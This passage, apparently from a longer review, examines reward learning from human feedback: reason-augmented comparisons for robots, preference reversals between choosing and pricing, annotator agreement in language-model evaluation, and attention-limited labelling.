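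In the model, the choice and the reason are independent once the reward is fixed, so an expert can pick the wrong clip and still name the right feature. If the expert picked the slower clip "because of speed", the learner would assign almost equal probability to all three drivers. Basu and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, in which a feature is a likely reason only if it favours the chosen clip.

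### Simulated drivers and ten students

Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated drivers, using seven features that included speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. The learner asked up to 40 questions, chosen by volume removal. With error-free experts, adding reasons improved all four measures of learning. The effect was clearest in the probability the learner gave the true reward (p < 0.0001) and least clear in how closely its best guess matched the true weights (p = 0.02). Perhaps the reasons mainly made the learner confident sooner.

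They then varied how reliably the simulated expert named the right feature, while the learner kept assuming the same moderate reliability. Performance ranged from the level reached with comparisons alone, when the reasons were random, to the level reached with a perfect expert. Bad reasons therefore wasted effort but did little harm to performance, at least when the comparisons were free of error.

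In the user study, ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 that also asked for a reason, which they could skip if unsure. The learner inferred one reward from each set. Each student then saw the best drive under each reward in ten new situations. They chose the drive learned from comparisons with reasons 74 per cent of the time, and also rated it higher for matching what they wanted and for balancing safety and efficiency.

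This is a good result for a small study, but the 100 or so choices are not independent, because each student judged the same two rewards ten times. Each student also gave up to 40 answers with the richer method, against 20 with plain comparisons. The extra answers probably took little time, since the students had already watched both clips, but it would have been fairer to compare the two methods at equal time.

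### Why the comparisons seemed to improve

In a pilot with a few people before the main study, the fitted β for comparisons was unexpectedly higher when people also gave reasons (5.65) than when they only compared clips (1.6). If one clip is better by 0.5, a β of 5.65 corresponds to choosing correctly 94 per cent of the time, and a β of 1.6 to 69 per cent.

Basu and colleagues suggest that the pairs may have been easier to compare, because their learner picked pairs that differed in very few features to make the reasons informative. Most participants also felt that giving reasons made them better at comparing (6.0 on a seven-point scale). The pilot can't separate these two explanations because nobody showed people the same pairs with and without the second question.

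The rise in β may also exaggerate the improvement. β measures accuracy relative to the gap in reward, and pairs that differ only slightly and in only a few features tend to have small gaps. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has a β of 1.6 if the typical gap is 1.37, and a β of 5.65 if the typical gap is 0.39.

The pilot also makes the simulations with noisy experts harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues gave the two methods different levels of comparison noise in those simulations, so the noisy runs don't isolate what the reasons contributed, whereas the runs with error-free experts do.

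### When the expert doesn't know why

Some choices have no main reason. Basu and colleagues therefore let a simulated expert answer "I don't know" when all seven features were about equally likely reasons (each with a probability between 0.08 and 0.21). After that answer, the learner used only the comparison. The table shows the learner's belief after 40 questions.

| | Belief in the true reward | Belief in similar rewards |
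|---|---|---|
| The expert must always give a reason | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| The expert may say "I don't know" | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| The same, and the learner predicts this when choosing questions | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Letting the expert decline to give a reason helped, as expected, because a forced reason is mostly noise. But when the learner also tried to avoid questions that the expert would decline, it did about as badly as with no reasons. Basu and colleagues were surprised and suspect that volume removal works poorly when the learner must also predict whether the expert will decline. They tested only one true reward, so the loss may be smaller for other rewards.

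The learner also ignored the information in "I don't know" answers. Under the simulated expert's rule, that answer rules out every reward for which one feature clearly dominates the difference between the clips, so a learner that trusted the rule could have used the answer as evidence.

### Learning from what people leave out

A person who explains a choice by one feature also suggests that the others mattered less. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this to create extra data. If someone prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour, the learner assumes that the preference would hold if the two mushrooms' weights were swapped. It adds this hypothetical comparison to its data, and does the same for every other combination of unmentioned features. When k unmentioned features differ between the options, one answer yields 2ᵏ − 1 extra comparisons. If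 the mushrooms have six features and the person names one, that is up to 31.

The inference is riskier if people name only their main reason instead of every feature that mattered. Suppose colour contributes 3 to the preference and four unmentioned features contribute 1 each, all in favour of the chosen mushroom. After exchanging all four, the chosen mushroom is ahead by 3 on colour and behind by 4 on the other features, so the method gives the wrong answer to the imaginary comparison. Peng and colleagues limit such errors by exchanging only the values that appear in the pair, instead of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

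Besides asking for a description, their learner asks which option is better on each feature. In simulations, it learned faster with both than with either alone, and much faster than with plain comparisons. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward. Using both also beat plain comparisons in a flight-booking task, where the language model GPT-4 translated real written descriptions, such as a wish for few stops, into a list of relevant features.

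Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and each person answered 30 questions about mushrooms. The learning results matched the simulations. Judging every feature took longer than making plain comparisons (p = 0.03) and was more frustrating (p = 0.01). The group that also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration, which is odd because that group had more to do. With 12 people per group, this result may reflect who happened to be in that one. The larger limitation is that participants used a reward function the researchers gave them instead of their own tastes. The researchers also trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so they knew exactly which features mattered.

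### Telling people what the learner is unsure about

The learner can also name a feature before the person responds. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for gaps in its demonstrations. A feature the teacher pays attention to keeps a fairly steady value across demonstrations, while a neglected feature varies widely. A language model first filters out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

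Twelve people guided a real robot arm carrying a mug, under three conditions. The table shows how three further demonstrations changed the quality of the learned behaviour, on a scale where the best and worst available trajectories differ by 1.

| Before demonstrating, the person | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Received no guidance | −0.018 |
| Watched the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Heard which feature the robot was unsure about | +0.021 |

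Only the explanation led to an improvement, though a small one. Much of it came from the learner giving the named feature more weight when interpreting the demonstrations, on the assumption that the person had attended mainly to that feature. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. However, the explanation did change how people moved the arm. They concentrated on the named feature and let the others vary more, whereas people who only watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

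*Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, applies the same diagnosis to comparisons. Merker and colleagues build an "informed prior", a starting belief that keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, discards what they seemed to show about neglected ones, and holds the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain selects pairs that differ in those features. Each question can also come with an explanation that directs the person's attention to them. In the answer model, every feature has its own β, and the explanation sets β to zero for the features it leaves out.

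In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the informed prior improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with standard active learning over 20 set-ups. The peak gain of 30.8 per cent came after four questions in a task where the demonstrations had neglected two features. But the prior depends on a correct diagnosis. If the robot wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and starts from a worse position.

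Explanations helped less consistently in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, performance with explanations rose at first and then declined. The learner gained more and more information from the answers about the named feature but none about how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the learner becomes more certain, but they have not tested this.

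In the user study, 12 people tried all four combinations of prior and explanation, with ten questions for each of two tasks. The prior alone and the explanation alone improved the learned reward by similar amounts (p = 0.003 and p = 0.001, compared with having neither). Using both improved it more than expected from the separate gains. The explanations also reduced participants' workload.

| Condition | Workload | Average rank (1 = most preferred) |
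|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The differences in rank were not significant (p = 0.23). The study also gave the robot the correct diagnosis every time, so it doesn't show what happens when an explanation directs people to the wrong feature.

### Features that people can understand

A reason is useful only if the person giving it understands the learner's features. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their method. "Keeps to the middle of the lane" is easy to understand, but a reward learned by a neural network from camera images may have no feature that anyone could name. An expert's reason may also be missing from the list. RAEL has the same problem because its set of predicates is fixed.

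One remedy is to let people teach the missing feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a robot that treats a person's correction as a sign that a feature may be missing when none of its known features explains the correction well. The person then provides "feature traces" by moving the robot from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, for instance from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns a function trained to score every earlier point in a trace higher than every later one, so a trace of 20 points gives 190 ordered pairs. It then returns to the correction it could not explain. The person understands what the learned feature means, but must know what is missing and be able to demonstrate it.

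Another remedy is to let people explain their choices in ordinary language. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that always sees a large red box next to a small blue one. A person who picks the large box could be choosing by size or by colour. More comparisons of this kind can't show which, but the person can resolve the ambiguity by adding "because it is larger."

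Their method turns both the clip and the sentence into lists of numbers, φ and ψ, and splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as ψ and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ, φ_rest = φ − φ_reason.

The reward is φ·θ, where θ represents the task description, so the reward also splits into two parts. In the stricter version of the method, training makes the reason part predict the person's choice and pushes the other part to be equal for both clips. This makes the learned reward less likely to attribute a preference for the larger box to the box's colour.

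Hwang and colleagues trained the learner on tasks where size and colour always went together, and then swapped the colours. With camera images and four tasks, the learner that used reasons judged 96 per cent of the pairs correctly on the block-picking task, compared with 53 per cent for a similar learner without reasons. In a version without images, reasons improved accuracy in two tasks, made no difference in a third, where accuracy was already 100 per cent, and slightly lowered it in the fourth, from 91 to 86 per cent. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons preserved most of the benefit in the one task for which Hwang and colleagues report this figure.

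However, a program supplied all these reasons. In the block tasks, it nearly always gave the true cause in the same words, though Hwang and colleagues found that varied wording worked at least as well. They acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect. Even with ordinary language, the learner still needs some shared features, because it has to connect the words with what it observes. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) reports that comments on how a movement should change worked better than plain comparisons in user studies, but the system could only handle comments about objects in its training data.

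The evidence from real reasons is less encouraging. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 human comparisons of simulated off-road drives, with reasons from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". They also tried a penalty on learned rewards that are very large or change abruptly. Three annotators then judged the resulting behaviour without knowing which method had produced it. The table shows the percentage of the time they preferred it, for two weights on the learned reward.

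| Training | Setting 0.1 | Setting 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33 | 23 |
| Choices and reasons | 65 | 67 |
| Choices and penalty | 68 | 82 |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 67 | 80 |

Asking for reasons clearly worked better than asking for choices alone. But the penalty worked at least as well without taking any of the annotators' time, and adding reasons to it did not improve these ratings further. The reasons may have helped mainly by keeping the reward model from overfitting a small dataset. But using reasons and the penalty together kept the vehicle furthest from obstacles, so the reasons may still have given the reward model some useful information. Nayak and colleagues did not test whether reasons help when a misleading cue changes, the case in which Hwang and colleagues found the benefit.

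### Do people know their own reasons?

Even when the features are clear, people may not know why they chose as they did. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that people know their reasons much better than they would if, as an influential view in psychology holds, they mostly invented explanations of their behaviour afterwards. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes each, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were not simply inferring their reasons from what they had picked.

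This supports asking for reasons, but the conditions were favourable. The attributes were given in words, whereas someone who watches two drives has to work out what differs. Participants also described their general approach, not the reason for a particular choice. Only 40 per cent seemed to use a weighted sum of all the attributes, which is how Basu and colleagues model the reward. The others used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. People who do this can easily name a reason, but a learner that treats that reason as the largest term in a sum may misjudge how they would choose when that attribute is tied.

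### Whether the question changes the preference

A cue to look at one feature may change a person's answer without changing what they want. The learner in *Asking Smarter Questions* assumes this, and also that the person ignores every other feature. Suppose one clip keeps the mug further from the laptop but tilts it dangerously. A person who still considers both features picks the other clip, and the learner wrongly infers that they want the mug closer to the laptop. The informed prior reduces this risk by favouring pairs that differ mainly in the named feature.

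Directed attention can change choices. In *Focusing on Future Consequences Enhances Self-Controlled Dietary Choices*, people chose healthy food more often when they had to focus on the health consequences. The effect can also outlast the question. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked some of 49 students to analyse why they felt as they did about different strawberry jams. These students' preferences agreed less with expert ratings than those of students who had not analysed their reasons. Among 243 students choosing college courses, both analysing reasons and rating every attribute of every course had this effect. Looking for reasons changed what the students chose, and Wilson and Schooler think that it can lead people to base later choices on poor criteria. The students may not have chosen badly, though, because experts' taste in jam is not the right standard for a student's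 own preferences.

Hatgis-Kessell (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describes three ways to make people's choices better fit the learner's model of how people answer: showing them the quantities that the model uses, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question. The aim is to change how people express their preferences without changing their underlying reward. It is hard to check that the reward stays the same, because nobody can observe it directly.

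The robot studies by Merker and colleagues avoid the problem by telling participants which objectives to pursue, so these studies can't show whether an explanation would alter someone's own goals. The students in the driving study used their own preferences, but they judged the final drives after answering the reason questions. If those questions had made them care more about the listed features, that alone would have favored the drive learned from their reasons. A cleaner test would record some of each person's choices before mentioning any features, then check which of the two learned rewards predicts those choices better.

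## Repeated and large-scale judgements: whether answers depend on how the question is put

A learner that combines comparisons, ratings and prices assumes that they all express one underlying reward. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found reason to doubt this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They asked people to judge the same gambles in two ways, and most gave conflicting answers.

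### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The two gambles in each pair had nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. Someone who values one bet more should choose it and ask more for it.

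| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

After choosing the safe bet, students still put a higher price on the long shot five times out of six, and 127 of the 173 did so every time. Random slips can't explain this. Suppose a share p of the students truly prefer the safe bet, and people misreport at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The table would then require p(1 − p) to be about 0.29, but it can't exceed 0.25. The students weren't indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

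Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and then not lowering it enough to allow for poor odds. When choosing, people can compare the two bets attribute by attribute, so they have no such starting point. A second experiment, with buying prices, supports this. The size of the long shot's prize affected only the prices, and the possible losses affected only the choices. Reversals of the same kind fell to 27 per cent of all answers.

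In a third experiment, 14 people played for real money after long individual instructions, and 11 still reversed at least once. The experimenter showed these 11 that their answers conflicted. If that didn't persuade them, he described how someone could exploit the conflict by selling them the long shot at their own price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, and buying that back for less. Six people changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three after hearing how they could be exploited. Two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found such reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

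### Matching against choosing

Choices can also conflict with matching, in which a person fills in a number that makes two options equally good. In a 1975 experiment by Slovic, people stated how many home runs a baseball player with the better batting average would need to be as valuable as a player with a worse average and 26 home runs. When they later chose between players they had made equal, they tended to pick the one with the better average. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explained such results by the prominence effect, in which people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they match.

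Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, tested this with medical dilemmas. One matching question asked how many male patients a project would have to save to be as attractive as a project that saves 100 female patients. In two large studies, 88 to 95 per cent of participants treated men and women as equally valuable when matching. When the same people had to choose between the two projects (at least a month later in one study), over 80 per cent helped the women. Perhaps they used sex only to break a tie, but the learner can't distinguish that from valuing women more by the forced choice alone.

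Suppose a learner fits one reward to all these answers, using the exponential answer model with β = 1. The matching answers imply no gap between the two projects, while an 80 per cent share of the choices implies a gap of 1.39. With the gambles, students chose the two kinds of bet about equally often, which implies almost no gap, but priced the long shot higher 88 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 2.0. An equal mix of choices and prices gives a gap of 0.8, which fits neither. Lowering β doesn't solve this, just as it didn't for the consistently optimistic experts in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations.

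A separate answer model for each question format might solve this problem. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared attractiveness ratings of gambles with prices, and their data contradicted the theory of Tversky and colleagues. Under certain conditions, the data were consistent with people valuing money and probabilities the same way in both tasks, but adding the two values when rating and multiplying them when pricing. One reward could then underlie both formats, and the learner would need the right combination rule for each.

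This bears on Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to ask labellers for prices. Their labellers saw both responses and priced the improvement from one to the other, whereas the students priced each bet alone. Seeing both responses may prevent some reversals, but we can't assume that prices are a neutral measure of value.

### How annotators judge language models

The annotators who judge language models now answer in several formats. In *TaP* (2025), they pick the better of two responses or call a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they say whether one response is much better than the other, slightly better, or about the same. Some recent methods use ordered lists of responses. Others use ratings, as in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), where nine people rated responses.

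Written criteria, or rubrics, add a step between the answer and the reward. An evaluator, usually another language model, scores each response on criteria such as correctness or relevance, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model proposed the criteria after seeing examples of people's choices, and the learner fitted the weights to those choices. The reward predicted 72.8 per cent of clear preferences among new participants, compared with 59.6 per cent for a language model that judged the responses directly. The criteria give the learner something like reasons for people's choices, although the annotators only compared two responses.

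### Agreement with others and with oneself

Measured agreement varies widely between studies. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored the sections of research papers twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. This last study reports agreement as Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

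| Study | Judgement | Between people | Same person again |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Better response, or a tie | Nearly 80% the same | – |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Better research idea, or a tie | 44% the same, 10% opposed | – |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | Rating of a response | Correlation 0.97 | – |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* | Similarity, from 1 to 5 | α from 0.33 (meaning) to 0.61 (form) | Always within one point |
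| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Better response, in five grades | – | Same side 68% of the time |
| *From Citations to Contributions* | Score for a section | – | Rank correlation 0.89 |

These figures are not directly comparable. A correlation is high when the responses differ greatly in quality, because everyone can tell a very good response from a very bad one. A tie option lowers exact agreement, since one person may see a small difference where another sees none. The people who compared research ideas gave the same answer less than half the time, but they rarely chose different ideas as the better one.

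The similarity ratings suggest that people can give stable answers and still disagree with one another. An annotator's repeated ratings were always within one point of each other, even after a long delay and with the two responses in reverse order, whereas two random ratings from 1 to 5 would be that close 52 per cent of the time. Different annotators agreed much less, especially about meaning, probably because they had different ideas of what counts as similar. Preferences may be less stable than these judgements of similarity.

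The repeated preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less stable. Ten people judged 75 pairs of responses to their own past queries again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and gave the same preference in 51 cases (68 per cent). If every change was a mistake, this is the rate expected from people who give their true preference 80 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). People repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences and 17 of 29 slight ones. The researchers therefore used only strong preferences to train and test their reward model, which left 291 of 821 usable judgements. But a difference this large between strong and slight preferences would arise by chance about one time in six, so it is weak grounds for discarding so much data.

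In *From Citations to Contributions*, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its own scores with a rank correlation of 0.95, more closely than people did. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a model can repeat the same bias every time.

The wording of the instructions also affects the answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa, a measure of agreement similar to α, from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

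### When ratings and comparisons disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, the best-known test of format for language models, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses and separately asked annotators to choose between two responses or call them equal. They then checked whether annotators chose the response with the higher rating. The table shows the percentage of 500 pairs in each combination.

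| | Chose the first | Called them equal | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rated higher | 13.1 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Equal ratings | 12.4 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| Second rated higher | 6.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 |

The two formats agreed on 40.6 per cent of the pairs. Bansal and colleagues call this an inconsistency problem, but most of the mismatches involve a tie in one format, and only 14.2 per cent are reversals. Different people may also have annotated the two formats, in which case some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between them.

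Bansal and colleagues measured how often one annotator agreed with the majority of three others on the comparisons, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. The agreement rate was 62.7 per cent. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1 per cent. By this rough check, ratings and comparisons conflicted about as much as different people did within one format, so there is little sign that format had an extra effect.

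The measured improvement depended on the format in which people judged the trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who trains and tests in the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

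The 2026 studies above changed the wording, order or date of the question, but did not give the same annotators both formats. Erlandsson and colleagues gave the same people both formats and found a much clearer effect than Bansal and colleagues did, though they used moral dilemmas rather than language model responses.

### When annotators miss what matters

An annotator may also fail to notice the most important difference between two responses. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a label as an imperfect measurement of the judgement that the person would reach after considering everything relevant. If Δ is the gap in reward according to that considered judgement, then

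log-odds of choosing the first response = η + β · Δ.

The number η represents a default preference, such as for the response on the left or the one in a familiar format. β plays the same role as the rationality coefficient, but here it measures attention and differs from question to question. It is high if one response is plainly incoherent, and low if finding the flaw takes careful checking.

For example, suppose a fluent answer contains a subtle medical error that makes it worse by 3, but β is only 0.1. With no default, annotators pick the better answer 57 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 0.3 and treats a dangerous error as minor. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, although the labels look the same in both cases.

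Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The flaw in C is easy to see next to B but hard to see next to A. The table uses one of the settings in which Xing reports a reversal, with the same number of labels for each pair.

| Pair | True gap | Annotators who pick the better one | Prediction of the fitted reward |
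|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

The standard method gives each response one score and fits the scores to the labels. It puts B above A because B wins 64 per cent of all its comparisons and A wins 60 per cent. More labels would just confirm these percentages. Xing also proved that no method can separate reward, attention and defaults using the choices alone, so a larger reward model wouldn't solve the problem.

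The learner also needs many more labels when attention is low. Suppose it knows that the gap is 1 and has to find out which response is better, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Xing's bound implies that it needs at least 4 labels if β is 1, and at least 325 if β is 0.1.

One sign of uneven attention is that the log-odds don't add up. If a single score for each option explains the choices, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must sum to those of A over C. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Across 32 models and 15,001 votes, 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds didn't fit any set of scores, against an average of 2.5 per cent from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The effect weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Combining votes from different people on different prompts could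 also produce this effect.

So one score per model describes these votes well, which is only limited reassurance. If annotators consistently favour confident answers, the log-odds can add up perfectly while the learned reward includes that bias. The votes also don't reflect flaws that nobody notices.

Xing's main remedy is to increase annotators' attention to the comparisons that matter, for example by helping them check the answers. Developers should also be suspicious of nearly even votes on safety questions, and could record answering times as a further clue. Xing tested none of these measures in language-model training. Pointing annotators to a possible flaw should raise β for that flaw, but it may draw attention away from others, as with the robot that named a feature.

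### Learning from the order of ratings

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, prefer ratings to comparisons. They object that a comparison carries little information and can't show that both options are bad. Their method, R4, uses ratings without assuming that the steps between them are equal:

1. It takes one trajectory at random from each rating class, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good".
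2. It adds up the rewards that the current reward model predicts for each trajectory.
3. It ranks the trajectories by these totals, using a smooth version of ranking that allows gradual adjustment.
4. It changes the reward model to reduce the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

If three trajectories are rated 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. An earlier method pushes all the trajectories in a class towards the same total, whereas R4 lets the totals differ. Kharyal and colleagues proved that R4 accepts exactly the rewards that put every trajectory in a higher class above every trajectory in a lower one. The proof assumes error-free ratings.

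Eight people tested R4 on one or both of two simulated robot tasks, giving 100 ratings per task. Each person chose how many rating classes to use, from 4 to 12, and they often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards. R4 still led to faster learning than the earlier rating method (p < 0.006), and participants reported a low workload. The human study didn't test pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't show that ratings are better than pairs. In simulations with equal numbers of answers, R4 learned significantly faster than three comparison methods in three of six tasks, but the simulated ratings came directly from the true reward.

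Each participant also had a separate reward model, so the learner never had to combine one person's 4 classes with another's 12. Language-model developers would have to combine such scales, because they usually pool ratings from many annotators. One person's standards can also drift. After watching a robot fall over for an hour, someone may call a clumsy walk "good", and later call the same walk "poor". Kharyal and colleagues allow for changing standards by merging the lowest classes as behaviour improves. But if the meaning of "good" changes, old and new "good" ratings no longer belong in the same class.

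### Choosing pairs on a budget

Comparisons avoid the problem of different scales, but there can be far too many of them: 100 responses make 4,950 possible pairs. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated several ways of choosing among pairs. Their best method on small and medium budgets, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds like a chess tournament. After each round it updates the scores and gives priority to pairs with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better.

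Despite its name, the method uses a score that is exactly half the volume-removal score, not the full information gain, so it too can favour pairs for which a person can only guess. The simulated expert didn't tire of close comparisons or miss hidden flaws, so the saving could be much smaller with people.

### Four reasons why answers differ

A disagreement in the data can have at least four causes, and they call for different remedies.

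| Cause | How it shows | How richer questions can help | How they can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | One person's answers to the same question vary at random | Options for ties and strength mark the shaky answers | Long lists leave more room for error |
| Real differences between people | Each person is stable, but people disagree | Reasons show what each person values | Ratings add differences in how people use the scale |
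| Effects of the format | Answers shift in one direction when the format changes | Asking in two formats exposes the shift | Every new format can add its own bias |
| Preferences formed while answering | Answers depend on what came before or what the question mentions | Very little | Naming features or asking for reasons can shape the preference |

Learners can reduce the effect of slips without asking richer questions, by repeating some questions or giving less weight to unreliable people. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate each trainer's reliability while the agent learns, based on how well that trainer's feedback fits the rest of what the learner knows. They tested this method only with simulated trainers. The method also assumes that there is one right answer. When people judge matters of taste, the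 learner would treat someone with an unusual but stable preference as unreliable, and so discount a real difference as if it were a slip.

Written criteria carry a similar risk. If every annotator must apply the same list, agreement may rise because people have stopped using their own values. That is desirable when they are judging factual accuracy, but it hides the differences a developer needs to see when trying to learn what different users prefer.

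Preferences formed while answering are the hardest to deal with, because there may be no earlier preference to recover. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants explained that his valuation of a bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". This could mean that the format distorted a settled value, or that he had no settled value until someone asked. Repeating the question doesn't always distinguish these possibilities, since people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

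A better experiment would give the same people the same items in two formats, twice in each, some days apart. Changes within a format would show how much people vary from day to day. Any further conflict between the formats would be due to the format, and disagreement between people that stayed stable within a format would reflect differences between them. Giving half the participants questions about reasons between the two sessions could test whether the questions themselves shape preferences.

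### The case for plain pairs

Plain comparisons have advantages when many people contribute answers. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites a series of studies in which assessors agreed more when they made comparisons than when they made other judgements. Two annotators who order the responses in the same way give the same answers, even if one would never rate anything above 5 out of 7. Annotators also see both options together, so they can compare them point by point. And if all the data come in one format, the learner doesn't need to reconcile several.

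Using only one format does not remove that format's bias, however. The prominence effect appears when people choose between options, so a learner trained only on comparisons may give too much weight to whatever is easiest to justify, with no answers in a second format to reveal this. A sensible compromise is to use comparisons for most of the data and ask a small sample of annotators the same questions in another format.

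A tie option is worth adding even to plain pairs, because a forced choice turns indifference into an apparent preference. Language models show this too. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers asked 24 models for stated preferences and allowed neutral answers, whose share ranged from 48 to 100 per cent across the models. But a tie option helps only if the learner uses the ties. Bansal and colleagues removed them before training on comparisons, since the standard method cannot handle them. The answer model that Bıyık and colleagues used for robots includes "about equal", and would let the learner treat a tie as evidence that two responses are close in value.
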